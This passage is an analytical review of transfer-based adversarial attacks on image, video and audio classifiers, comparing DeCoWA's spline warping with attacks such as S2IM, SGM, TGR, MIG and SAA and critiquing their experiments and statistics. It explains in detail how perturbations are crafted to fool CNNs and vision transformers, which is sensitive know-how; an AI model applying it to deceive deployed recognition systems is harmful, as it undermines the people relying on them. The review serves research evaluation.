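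The heat maps may also be misaligned, because Lin and colleagues placed each one on the original photograph, even when it shows the response to a transformed copy. A warp moves the parts of the bird, so unless they reversed the warp on the map, a region that was on the body in the warped copy could appear on the wing in the photograph. The maps are coarse too. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM maps usually come from, has only 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide.

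Transfer depends on whether the same pixel changes raise the loss on both networks. Even perfectly aligned maps would not establish this, because they show only which parts of an image support a class in each network. Two networks can both use the wing but respond to opposite changes in its pixels, so a perturbation that raises the loss on one would lower it on the other. Lin and colleagues could have measured this directly by comparing ResNet-50's gradient, averaged over warps, with ViT-B/16's gradient on the same images, then repeating the comparison with shifts of similar size instead of warps.

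## What the experiments on the warping attack found

On images, DeCoWA transfers better than the five attacks that Lin and colleagues compared it with. It left the target model with the lowest accuracy in 23 of the 24 combinations of surrogate and target, and tied for the lowest in the other. This doesn't show that DeCoWA specifically helps attacks transfer between CNNs and transformers, because an attack that is stronger overall will also do better on transformers. The published results allow a rough check of whether DeCoWA has a specific cross-family benefit or is just stronger overall, but the paper doesn't include that calculation.

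### Results on images

The surrogates were two CNNs, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, and the targets were eight vision transformers and four other CNNs. The photographs came from a set of 1,000 that, according to *The Ultimate Combo* (2023), was collected for an adversarial machine learning competition at NeurIPS 2017. All the attacks used MI-FGSM with a budget of 16 and ten iterations.

Besides SIM, Admix and S2IM, the rivals were DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, and TIM, which imitates small shifts by smoothing the gradient. The strongest was S2IM, which Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, designed to vary an image's frequencies. It makes each copy as

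$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big( \mathcal{D}(x + \eta) \odot M \big),$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\mathcal{D}$ is the discrete cosine transform, which expresses the whole image as a sum of wave patterns. $M$ multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random factor around 1, and $\mathcal{D}^{-1}$ turns the result back into an image. Long and colleagues argue that networks look at similar regions of an image but rely on different frequencies, so transformations such as SIM and Admix don't imitate a wide enough range of models.

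The table gives the mean remaining accuracy, calculated from the results for individual targets. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Inception-v3 to 8 transformers | Inception-v3 to 4 CNNs | ResNet-50 to 8 transformers | ResNet-50 to 4 CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.7% | 91.4% | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| TIM | 70.6% | 50.9% | 61.6% | 35.2% |
| SIM | 62.9% | 38.5% | 47.8% | 21.1% |
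| DIM | 61.9% | 34.8% | 48.2% | 20.5% |
| Admix | 53.2% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 11.9% |
| S2IM | 48.6% | 23.9% | 28.8% | 8.6% |
| DeCoWA | 34.0% | 15.7% | 22.0% | 6.0% |

On transformers, DeCoWA lowered the mean from S2IM's 48.62% to 33.97% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from 28.84% to 21.99% with ResNet-50. The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the warp. S2IM on ResNet-50 did better against the transformers than DeCoWA on Inception-v3.

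The results table has no row for plain MI-FGSM, so it shows how much warping improves on other transformations but not on using none.

### Is the gain larger across families?

Measured in percentage points, it is. Measured as a share of the accuracy that S2IM left, it isn't:

| Surrogate | Targets | Gain over S2IM | Share of S2IM's remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | transformers | 14.7 points | 30% |
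| Inception-v3 | CNNs | 8.3 points | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | transformers | 6.9 points | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | CNNs | 2.7 points | 31% |

Transformers classified roughly a quarter to a third fewer images correctly under DeCoWA than under S2IM, and CNNs classified about a third fewer.

The gain in points is a poor measure here because the CNN targets' accuracy was already close to zero. S2IM run on ResNet-50 left them with 8.6% accuracy, so no attack could have gained more than 8.6 points. DeCoWA would have had to reduce the CNNs' accuracy to 1.8% to match the 6.9 points it gained on transformers. Success rates have the same problem. With this surrogate, DeCoWA raised the success rate on transformers by a factor of 1.10, while even a perfect attack could have raised it on CNNs by a factor of only 1.09.

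The share of remaining accuracy is also less reliable when little accuracy remains. The last few images may be unusually hard to attack, which would make the gain on CNNs look too small. The figures are also based on few images. On a typical CNN target, the number still classified correctly after the ResNet-50 attack fell from about 86 to about 60. The difference between 24% and 31% could easily be noise, so I wouldn't read it as evidence that warping helps less across families.

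DeCoWA's improvement is about the same on transformers and CNNs when measured by the odds, meaning the number of images still classified correctly for each one misclassified. This measure treats success and failure alike. With Inception-v3, DeCoWA cut the odds by 46% on transformers and 41% on CNNs. With ResNet-50, it cut them by 30% on transformers and 33% on CNNs.

The step from Admix to S2IM is a useful comparison because Long and colleagues developed S2IM to improve transfer in general and used six CNNs as their standard models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, S2IM improved on Admix by 7.4 points on transformers and 3.3 on CNNs. The gain on transformers is larger than the one DeCoWA then added, and it also becomes smaller than the gain on CNNs when expressed as a share (20% against 28%). Any stronger attack would therefore be likely to gain more points on transformers than on CNNs in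 this experiment.

The attacks also rank in nearly the same order for both families. The order is identical with Inception-v3, and with ResNet-50 only SIM and DIM swap places, which are less than a point apart. Lin and colleagues note that attacks that do well across families generally do well within one.

Some individual results favour a cross-family effect. When S2IM was run on Inception-v3, ResNet-101 kept 36.2% accuracy, close to the transformers TNT-S (33.4%) and LeViT-256 (38.9%). DeCoWA lowered accuracy by 7.4 points more than S2IM did on ResNet-101, but by 11.8 and 16.1 points more on the two transformers, and a floor near zero can't explain that difference. But ResNet-101 is only one CNN, and DeCoWA's largest proportional gain over S2IM among the 12 targets was on another CNN, EfficientNet, whose accuracy fell from 21.4% to 9.5%.

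DeCoWA's gain also varied greatly among the transformers. It was smallest on ViT-B/16, the original design, where DeCoWA removed 17% of the remaining accuracy with Inception-v3 and 7% with ResNet-50. The largest gains were on LeViT-256 (41% with Inception-v3) and Visformer-S (42% with ResNet-50), which both contain convolutions. Architecture alone doesn't explain these differences, because DeiT-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but a different training recipe, and DeCoWA removed 34% of its remaining accuracy with Inception-v3 and 26% with ResNet-50. Training probably accounts for much of the difference, as it seems to for the gap between families in general.

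### What the main experiments leave out

Lin and colleagues say in the abstract that DeCoWA also works for transfer from transformers to CNNs. In the main paper, the evidence for this comes from video, and all the image results use a CNN as the surrogate. The image experiments with ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B as surrogates are in the supplementary material.

The main text also does not isolate the effect of the constraint that gives the method its name. It defines an unconstrained version, the "vanilla" warping transformation, which uses the random offsets without refining them. It shows one image warped both ways, with more distortion from the unconstrained warp, but reports no transfer results for the unconstrained version. The gains over S2IM could therefore come entirely from random warping. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* later tested splines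 without the refining step, but compared them with changes of perspective, not with constrained splines.

A proper test of the constraint would need at least three versions of the attack: 15 refined warps per iteration, 15 unrefined ones and 30 unrefined ones. The last would use as many gradient computations as DeCoWA. If it transferred as well as DeCoWA, the constraint would be no better than using the same amount of computation on more random warps. The test should also vary the range of the random offsets, since refining a warp may do little more than make it milder.

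### Video

If each frame of a video had its own random warp, a stationary object would seem to jitter. The cosine function from which Lin and colleagues draw the offsets makes the control points swing back and forth over the clip instead. With 32 frames and nine control points, there are 576 offsets in all. Writing $\hat{\xi}^{(i)}$ for the refined offsets of frame $i$, the blending step that follows is

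$$\hat{\xi}^{(i+1)} \leftarrow d \cdot \hat{\xi}^{(i)} + (1 - d) \cdot \hat{\xi}^{(i+1)}.$$

A larger $d$ makes the movement smoother. Suppose $d = 0.5$ and the refined offsets of one control point in four successive frames are 0, 4, 4 and 4. Blending them in order gives 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, so the sudden jump becomes gradual. However, blending also changes the warps that the refining step produced, so the surrogate's loss may not stay as low.

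The experiment used 469 videos from the validation set of Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action clips. The models were two CNNs, I3D and SlowFast, and two transformers, TimeSformer and a video version of Swin. Each model served as the surrogate for attacks on the other three. The experiment compared the warping attack with I-FGSM (also called BIM), DIM and SIM, but not with S2IM or Admix. SIM was the strongest of the three rivals in every pair. The table averages the remaining accuracy over the pairs in each direction, with gains calculated before rounding.

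| Direction | Pairs | I-FGSM | SIM | DeCoWA | Gain over SIM | Share of SIM's remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 2 | 92.4% | 72.1% | 69.8% | 2.2 points | 3% |
| CNN to transformer | 4 | 96.9% | 84.1% | 81.1% | 3.0 points | 4% |
| Transformer to CNN | 4 | 91.6% | 60.7% | 47.3% | 13.3 points | 22% |
| Transformer to transformer | 2 | 89.6% | 61.8% | 53.0% | 8.8 points | 14% |

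The attack transfers weakly from CNNs to transformers, the direction that the image experiments cover. The transformers still classified about four in five videos correctly, and DeCoWA's lead over SIM is only about 14 videos. DeCoWA led in all six pairs with a CNN surrogate, so its advantage is probably real but small.

The gains are much larger with transformer surrogates. Lin and colleagues also notice this, but it fits badly with their reason for warping. They argue that CNNs overfit to local patterns and that warping discourages this. If so, CNN surrogates should benefit most. Transformer surrogates may respond better to any input transformation. SIM, which involves no warping, improved on I-FGSM by 31 points when attacks transferred from transformers to CNNs, but by only 13 points in the other direction.

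The difference between 22% and 14% in the last two rows is the best evidence in the paper that warping particularly helps attacks transfer between model families, but the whole difference comes from one surrogate, Swin. With Swin as the surrogate, DeCoWA removed 28% of the accuracy that remained under SIM on the CNNs and 15% on TimeSformer. With TimeSformer as the surrogate, it removed about 14% on both the CNNs and Swin. Swin computes attention within small windows, which makes it the more CNN-like of the two, so it isn't the clearest example of a transformer surrogate.

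### Audio

For sound, the attack warps spectrograms, which are charts of frequency against time, so it shifts sounds slightly in time and pitch. Lin and colleagues tested it on 2,518 recordings of places such as parks, airports and buses, using four models that classify the type of place. In these tests they combined the warp with I-FGSM, without momentum.

None of the four models is a transformer. Hou, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Relation-guided acoustic scene classification aided with event embeddings*, describe their model, RGASC, as a VGG-style CNN and list PANN and the University of Surrey baseline as CNNs too. The fourth model, ERGL, comes from Hou, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-dimensional Edge-based Audio Event Relational Graph Representation Learning for Acoustic Scene Classification*. It uses a CNN to extract features and a graph network to relate them, with a form of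 attention in some steps. The audio results therefore can't support the abstract's claim that the attack transfers between CNNs and transformers on all three kinds of data.

The experiments provide some evidence about transfer in general. Averaged over the 12 pairs of different models, remaining accuracy was 41.9% under I-FGSM, 50.2% under SIM and 39.4% under DeCoWA. DeCoWA lowered accuracy more than I-FGSM in every pair, by 1.0 to 5.6 points. SIM did worse than I-FGSM in every pair, and even on its own surrogates, possibly because halving the values of a logarithmic spectrogram does not halve the loudness. I-FGSM is therefore the only meaningful comparison, and DeCoWA's average gain of 2.5 points over it is modest.

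The choice of models made far more difference than the warp. With PANN as the surrogate, I-FGSM left RGASC with 8.9% accuracy, ERGL with 22.7% and the baseline with 45.2%. The attack transferred best to RGASC and ERGL, which both learned to recognise sound events from labels that PANN had generated. ERGL's feature extractor is also derived from PANN's.

### How fair the image comparison is

DeCoWA used 300 gradient computations per image, at least twice as many as any rival. DIM and TIM used ten, and DIM also left the image untransformed half the time. Admix could have used 30 or 150, because the paper lists three mixed images per iteration, while Long and colleagues also used five rescaled copies of each. Attacks that used more computation generally ranked higher, but SIM used five times as many gradients as DIM and did no better. No experiment in the main paper holds computation constant.

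All five competing attacks are general input transformations, and none was designed for transformers. This is partly reasonable for the image experiments, because many attacks designed for transformers alter how gradients pass through attention, which is impossible on a CNN surrogate. The omission matters more in the video experiments, where two of the surrogates are transformers. The most informative comparison would have been with an attack intended for both CNNs and transformers. *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2023) presented one shortly before DeCoWA's publication, though perhaps too late to include.

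With 1,000 images, a remaining accuracy of 40% has a sampling margin of about plus or minus 3 points. The 15-point lead on transformers is far outside that margin, but the 2.7-point lead on ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50 falls within it. Both attacks were run on the same images, so the difference between them is more reliable than the margin alone indicates. However, the warps are random, and the paper reports one figure for each pair of models, with no measure of variation between runs. Researchers have used this set of images for years to develop and compare attacks, and the main paper mentions no separate images for choosing DeCoWA's settings. Wang and colleagues later included DeCoWA in a benchmark with a common protocol, which is a better basis for ranking it.

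Testing only a budget of 16 also limits the comparison between families. At a budget of 4 or 8, the CNN targets would keep more of their accuracy, so the gains on the two families could be compared without CNN accuracy being close to zero. Repeating the experiment at several budgets would also show how large a budget each attack needs to bring each target down to, say, 50% remaining accuracy. If warping lowered the required budget by a larger factor for transformers than for CNNs, that would be much stronger evidence of a cross-family effect than a difference in percentage points.

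## Attacks tied to one model family, and attempts to cover both

DeCoWA needs only a gradient from its surrogate, so it runs equally well on a CNN or a transformer. Other attacks improve transfer by changing calculations inside the surrogate, so they work only on networks that have the components they modify. Most of them change only the backward pass, which carries the gradient from the loss back to the pixels, so the network's predictions stay the same.

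### Two attacks designed for CNNs

A ResNet consists of blocks that compute $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$. The convolutional layers $f$, called the residual module, calculate a correction, and a skip connection adds the block's unchanged input to it. The gradient therefore has two routes back through every block. The skip gradient method (SGM) weakens the route through the residual module by a factor $\gamma$:

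$$\nabla_x J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L} \prod_{i=0}^{L-1} \left( 1 + \gamma \frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} \right) \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ scales the gradient each time it passes through a module, and setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary gradient. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.6. With three blocks, the gradient has eight routes. The direct route keeps its full weight, while routes through one, two or three modules get weights of 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, so the attack depends more on the short routes. This weighting needs no extra gradient computations.

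The idea for SGM came from an experiment in which Wang, Mo and colleagues used ResNet-18 to generate attacks on VGG19. Cutting off the gradient through the last two residual modules raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%. Cutting it off everywhere would leave too little information about the image, so SGM only weakens it. Their theoretical explanation covers a two-class model with two-dimensional inputs, under strict conditions, and the evidence for SGM is mainly experimental.

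SGM was developed for CNNs, but it also works on transformers. Every transformer layer has two skip connections, one around the attention and one around the small fully connected network that follows, and the same factor works on both.

Linear backpropagation (LinBP) changes how gradients pass back through the ReLU, a function in most older CNNs that replaces negative numbers with zero. In an ordinary backward pass, the ReLU also blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. Suppose its inputs are 2, −1, 0.5 and −3, and gradients of 4, 5, −2 and 1 arrive from the layer above. The ReLU passes on 4, 0, −2 and 0, whereas LinBP passes on all four unchanged. In residual blocks, LinBP also rescales the result to compensate for the larger gradient. A standard ViT uses a smooth function (GELU) instead of the ReLU, so it has no such on-off blocking to remove.

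The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes both attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the results for individual targets.

| Attack | Three CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| SGM | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| LinBP | 72.1% | 30.7% |

SGM multiplied the odds of success by about 1.9 on CNNs and 1.7 on transformers, so it helped almost equally on both. LinBP multiplied them by 2.6 on CNNs but only 1.5 on transformers, as one would expect of an attack that exploits something particular to CNNs.

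### Shifts, rescalings and convolution

TIM blurs a single gradient with a kernel $K$ instead of computing a gradient for every shifted copy:

$$\sum_{j} K_j \, \nabla_{x} J(f(\mathrm{shift}_j(x)), y) \;\approx\; K * \nabla_{x} J(f(x), y).$$

This shortcut assumes that shifting a picture shifts the surrogate's responses without otherwise changing them. Convolution has this property, except at the borders and in layers that skip positions. ViT-B/16 doesn't, because a three-pixel shift changes the content of all 196 patches and moves the object relative to the position information that the network adds to each patch.

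SIM instead rescales pixel values, and it only needs the network to keep recognising a darkened photograph, which both CNNs and transformers can do. In a CNN without constant terms, halving every pixel value would not change the predicted class, because every convolution response would also halve, and ReLU and pooling preserve the proportion. A ViT lacks this exact property because its position information stays at full strength and attention doesn't respond proportionally, but real CNNs lack it too because they contain constant terms.

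The results fit the argument better for TIM than for SIM. In the benchmark, TIM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled the CNNs on 47.9% of images and the transformers on 18.5%, both below plain MI-FGSM. SIM reached 62.2% and 38.3%, a proportionally larger gain on the transformers. SIM also did well with transformer surrogates in the video experiments by Lin and colleagues. The evidence conflicts even for TIM. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, also with ResNet-50, adding TIM to MI-FGSM raised average success on four transformers from 29.0% to 34.2%.

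### Attacks built on attention and patches

In a transformer layer, attention computes a new vector for patch $i$ from the value vectors $v_j$ of all the patches (each a transformed version of that patch's vector):

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( QK^\top / \sqrt{d} \right).$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ (queries and keys) also come from the patches' vectors, and $d$ is the length of a key. A change in the image affects the output in two ways, by changing the values $v_j$ and by changing the weights $A_{ij}$:

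$$\mathrm{d}o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \mathrm{d}v_j + \sum_j \mathrm{d}A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

PNA ("pay no attention") treats the attention weights as constants in the backward pass, which removes the gradient terms that come from how those weights change with the image. A conventional CNN has no such terms, because its filter weights are the same for every image.

PatchOut, which is usually used with PNA, randomly leaves out some patches of the perturbation in each iteration so that the attack can't depend on a particular combination of them. An attacker could also mask squares of the perturbation when attacking a CNN, but the squares wouldn't match any unit the network processes.

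*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces token gradient regularisation (TGR). Tokens are the vectors that represent patches inside the network. In the attention and fully connected parts of each layer, TGR removes the most extreme token gradients and scales down the rest. For example, if the gradients of six tokens in one channel are 0.3, −0.2, 5.1, 0.1, −4.0 and 0.4, it sets 5.1 and −4.0 to zero. The assumption is that such outliers reflect quirks of the surrogate. Adaptive token tuning (ATT) adjusts the scaling separately for each layer, uses the content of patches to choose which to discard, and weakens the gradient that passes through attention.

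The parts of TGR and ATT that act on queries, keys or attention weights cannot be applied to CNNs, which have none of these. An attack could still remove extreme gradients in a CNN's feature maps, but the positions there become fewer and coarser with depth, whereas a ViT keeps one token per patch throughout.

### How transformer attacks do on each family

Two studies give quite different impressions of how well these attacks transfer to CNNs. The benchmark uses a ViT surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses ViT-B/16 and a budget of 8. The table gives average success rates on unseen models.

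| Attack | Benchmark: 3 transformers | Benchmark: 4 CNNs | Gao: 5 transformers | Gao: 4 CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | not reported | not reported | 47.5% | 25.6% |
| PNA (with PatchOut in the benchmark) | 59.6% | 58.3% | 55.1% | 28.8% |
| TGR | 68.5% | 68.9% | 53.0% | 30.8% |
| ATT | 75.0% | 70.1% | 63.5% | 35.8% |

In the benchmark, TGR does as well on CNNs as on other transformers. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, though, it fooled four of the transformers on 54 to 66% of images and the CNNs on 20 to 37%. The gap was already there with MI-FGSM, to which TGR added 5.5 points on transformers and 5.2 on CNNs. ATT added 16 points on transformers and 10 on CNNs, so it may help somewhat more against transformers.

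The choice of targets probably explains much of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues included DeiT-B and CaiT-S/24, which are closely related to ViT. The benchmark's transformers are PiT, Visformer and Swin, which differ more from ViT, and its CNNs include VGG-16, which is easy to fool. In Gao and colleagues' tests, TGR succeeded 30.6% of the time on Visformer-S, about the same as on the CNNs. With Visformer-S as the surrogate, TGR did slightly better on CNNs (47.2%) than on transformers (42.0%). But the studies must also differ in some other way, because both tested TGR on Visformer and Inception-v3, and it did better on Visformer in one study and on Inception-v3 in the other.

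Gao and colleagues also propose their own attack, COGO, which combines an input transformation with a change to the backward pass. The input transformation uses the same discrete cosine transform as S2IM, but amplifies the wave patterns that are already strong:

$$X' = X \cdot (1 + \gamma E),$$

where $X$ holds the strengths of the patterns, $E$ is their normalised size, and $\gamma$ is now an amplification factor, set to 1. In photographs, these are mostly the low and middle frequencies, on which the team expects all transformers to rely. The change to the backward pass reduces gradients in the layers that produce queries, keys and values. In some transformers, COGO weakens channels whose gradients largely duplicate each other. In others, such as DeiT, it scales down the gradient of an extra token used in training. The published formula for that scaling seems to work against its purpose,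 because the factor lies between 0.5 and 1 and *rises* as the extra token's gradient grows.

With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, COGO reached 74.4% on transformers and 44.6% on CNNs. An ablation test separates its two parts:

| Version | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 46.6% | 30.5% |
| Input transformation only | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| Changed backward pass only | 62.4% | 45.9% |
| Both | 78.0% | 63.7% |

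COGO's input transformation, which would run on any surrogate, contributes more than the part built for transformers. Each part on its own improves transfer to CNNs by nearly as many points as transfer to transformers, even though COGO is designed around features that transformers share.

### Momentum integrated gradients

*Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, by Ma, Li and colleagues, tries to cover both families with one surrogate. Its attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), replaces the gradient with a quantity from research on explaining predictions. Integrated gradients estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction by adding up gradients along a straight path from a black image to the real one. With $s$ points on the path, and black as zero, the value for pixel $i$ is

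$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{s}x\big)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $f$ is the probability of a class. MIG accumulates these values with momentum and updates the image by their sign. (The sign has to point towards a lower probability of the correct class, which the printed algorithm leaves unclear.) The default settings are 20 points and 25 iterations, or 500 gradients per image.

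Ma and colleagues justify MIG by "implementation invariance", meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input have the same integrated gradients, even if their internals differ. Ordinary gradients also have this property, because they too depend only on the function from input to output, so it can't explain why MIG transfers better.

A more likely explanation is that MIG averages gradients over rescaled inputs, much as SIM does, because the points on its path are darkened copies of the image. The formula also multiplies by $x_i$, but this never reverses a sign, because pixel values aren't negative, and it hardly affects the momentum, because $x_i$ stays nearly constant during the attack. The two methods differ mainly in which brightness levels they use and how they weight them. In the benchmark, their success rates from ResNet-50 are within 1.2 points of each other on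 all seven unseen standard models. MIG averages 61.6% on CNNs and 38.5% on transformers, and SIM averages 62.2% and 38.3%. If this explanation is right, MIG is more a kind of input transformation than an alternative to one.

In their own tests on 5,000 images, Ma and colleagues report much larger gains over MI-FGSM:

| Surrogate | Attack | Three CNNs | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | MI-FGSM | 48.9% | 26.9% |
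| Inception-v4 | MIG | 87.1% | 63.0% |
| DeiT-B | MI-FGSM | 51.1% | 68.0% |
| DeiT-B | MIG | 81.2% | 89.9% |

MIG improves transfer in every direction, but a 24-point gap remains from Inception-v4 to transformers. Its success does not depend heavily on computing all 500 gradients. Ma, Li and colleagues found in *Supplementary Material for Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers* that using six points instead of 20 reduced average success by only 1.9 percentage points.

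Using a surrogate from each family did more to even out the results. With VGG19 as the only surrogate, MIG fooled CNNs on 85.1% of images and four transformers on 51.3%. With DeiT-S alone, the rates were 77.7% and 93.2%. Combining the integrated gradients of both networks in each iteration gave 90.0% and 92.5%. Adding two separately computed perturbations worked less well (73.8% and 87.6%), perhaps because each was computed without taking the other into account.

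Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* that attacks such as MIG had adopted integrated gradients naively. Their attack, MuMoDIG, uses several paths with different starting images and constrains each path to be monotonic. With ResNet-50 as the source model, it raised the average success rates in the benchmark to 84.1% on CNNs and 64.6% on transformers.

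### Aligning the surrogate with a second model

Spatial adversarial alignment (SAA), by Chen and colleagues, changes the surrogate itself before the attack. It retrains the surrogate for one pass through the training data so that its responses become more like those of a second network, the witness. The loss has three parts:

- a global part, which matches the two networks' class probabilities for the whole image
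- a local part, which trains the surrogate to predict, at each location in its last feature map, the class that the witness predicts there
- an adversarial part, which repeats both comparisons on images that the training procedure has altered to push the surrogate's output away from the witness's

The attacker then runs MI-FGSM or any other attack on the retrained surrogate, with no extra computation per image. The table gives average success rates for MI-FGSM at a budget of 16, excluding the surrogate as a target.

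| Surrogate | Witness | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 52.8% | 29.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 71.4% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 77.3% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 88.4% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B | none | 45.8% | 50.1% |
| ViT-B | ViT-B | 54.1% | 57.0% |
| ViT-B | ResNet-50 | 82.6% | 87.2% |

The gains are large in both directions, but they don't fit the idea that the surrogate learns what the other family uses. For a ResNet-50 surrogate, the CNN DenseNet-121 was a better witness than ViT-B even for attacking transformers, including ViT-B itself (30.5% success against 24.3%). Most of the gain on transformers also appeared when the witness was another ResNet-50. For a ViT-B surrogate, a CNN witness helped far more than a second ViT-B, but it raised success on transformers as much as on CNNs.

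Part of SAA's effect may come from something close to adversarial training. A witness that differs from the surrogate will often resist adversarial images computed against the surrogate, so training the surrogate to match the witness's outputs makes it resist them too. Awad and colleagues found that attacks transfer better across families when the surrogate was trained on adversarial images. Comparing SAA with ordinary adversarial training of similar strength would show how much the witness adds.

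The team's ablation test can't settle this, because its figures for the global part alone, supposedly obtained with ViT-B as the witness, are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a ResNet-50 witness. The headline improvement of 25.5 to 39.1% in transfer from CNNs to transformers is a relative gain over an earlier alignment method that matches only the networks' outputs. With ViT-B as the witness, the 25.5% corresponds to a rise from 37.5% to 47.1%, or 9.6 percentage points.

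### Joint attention distillation

In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a generator on both families at once. Their method, joint attention distillation (JAD), first computes adversarial images on VGG-16 and a ViT. For each network, it also maps the image regions that matter most to the prediction, using Grad-CAM for the CNN and attention weights for the ViT. JAD averages the two maps, giving more weight to the one with the higher average intensity. It then trains a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, to concentrate its changes where the combined map is high.

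The aim is to attack regions that both families use, but a weighted average of their maps can also pick out regions that only one uses. With equal weights, a region that scores 1 for the CNN and 0 for the ViT gets 0.5, the same as a region that scores 0.5 for both. Multiplying the maps would have favoured shared regions more directly.

In the comparison with transfer attacks, Li and colleagues report these average success rates at a budget of 16:

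| Listed surrogate | Attack | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MuMoDIG | 94.9% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | JAD | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B | ATT | 83.0% | 93.7% |
| ViT-B | JAD | 89.3% | 92.9% |

JAD's results look most impressive in the transfer direction where each single-surrogate attack does worst. But JAD has two advantages over those attacks. Its training data come from both a CNN and a transformer, and, as described, it queries the target during the attack and stops once the target makes a mistake. JAD is therefore partly a query-based attack, and the table doesn't measure transfer alone. The ResNet-50 row may also be based on very few images, because all six of JAD's success rates in it are multiples of 1/38. If the test used 38 images, each one changes the result by 2.6 percentage points.

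### Combining model-specific attacks with input transformations

PNA, TGR and ATT require a transformer surrogate and code that accesses its internal layers, and each new architecture may need its own version. An input transformation needs only the gradient with respect to the pixels. This more general approach isn't necessarily weaker, even on the surrogate for which a specialised attack was designed. With ViT-B as the surrogate, Wang, Mo and colleagues measured average success rates for TGR of 26.3% on three transformers and 16.1% on seven CNNs, compared with 51.5% and 34.1% for SIA, which transforms each block of the image differently. SIA averages gradients over several copies of the image, so some of its lead may come from extra computation.

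The two kinds of attack can also work together, since one changes the input and the other changes the backward pass. Adding SGM to SIA helped in all four directions:

| Surrogate | Targets | SIA | SIA with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7 CNNs | 69.5% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 transformers | 21.2% | 32.6% |
| ViT-B | 7 CNNs | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| ViT-B | 3 transformers | 51.5% | 61.8% |

Other combinations added less. Chen and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 with three input transformations combined: random resizing, shifts and the frequency changes of Long and colleagues. Aligning the surrogate with ViT-B raised the average on CNNs from 92.0% to 96.0%, but the average on transformers fell from 79.0% to 78.6%, with drops on three of the four models. The transformations alone did far better on transformers than alignment alone (47.1%).

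Alignment also seems to make the transformer-specific attacks redundant. With an unaligned ViT-B as the surrogate, TGR raised average success against CNNs from 45.8% to 62.8%. After the ViT-B was aligned with ResNet-50, TGR reached 81.4%, slightly below the 82.6% of plain MI-FGSM. PNA and PatchOut also did worse than MI-FGSM after alignment, and SGM did about the same.

MIG raises the success rates of DIM, TIM and SIM by 5 to 23 points when DeiT-S is the surrogate, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations still have relatively low success between model families.

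None of these experiments includes DeCoWA, although Wang, Mo and colleagues tested SGM with 35 other attacks. SGM would be easy to add to DeCoWA, and its gains with SIA make the combination promising. DeCoWA has two backward passes, one for the warp and one for the pixels, so the experiment would need to test SGM in each separately. Weakening the residual modules in the warp pass might make the warp less effective, even if weakening them in the pixel pass improves transfer.

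## Attacks that rearrange image blocks or search over many transformations

Several attacks use the same loop as DeCoWA but cut each temporary copy into blocks and change or move each block separately. Their results show whether a transformation must bend an image smoothly to improve transfer, or whether cruder changes work as well.

### Cutting the image into blocks

*Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) introduces the structure invariant attack (SIA). SIA cuts each copy of the image at random positions into a 3 by 3 grid of blocks and applies a randomly chosen operation to each block. There are ten operations, none of which is a warp. Five move pixels within the block by flipping it horizontally or vertically, rotating it by 180 degrees, or rolling it along either axis so that pixels pushed out on one side return on the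 other. The other five change pixel values by darkening the block, adding noise, shrinking and re-enlarging it, removing its finest detail, or blacking out a tenth of its pixels.

The blocks stay in place, so a dog's head may be upside down but is still at the same end of the body. Wang, Zhang and Zhang call the relative positions of the blocks the structure of the image, and argue that both people and networks need this structure to recognise an image.

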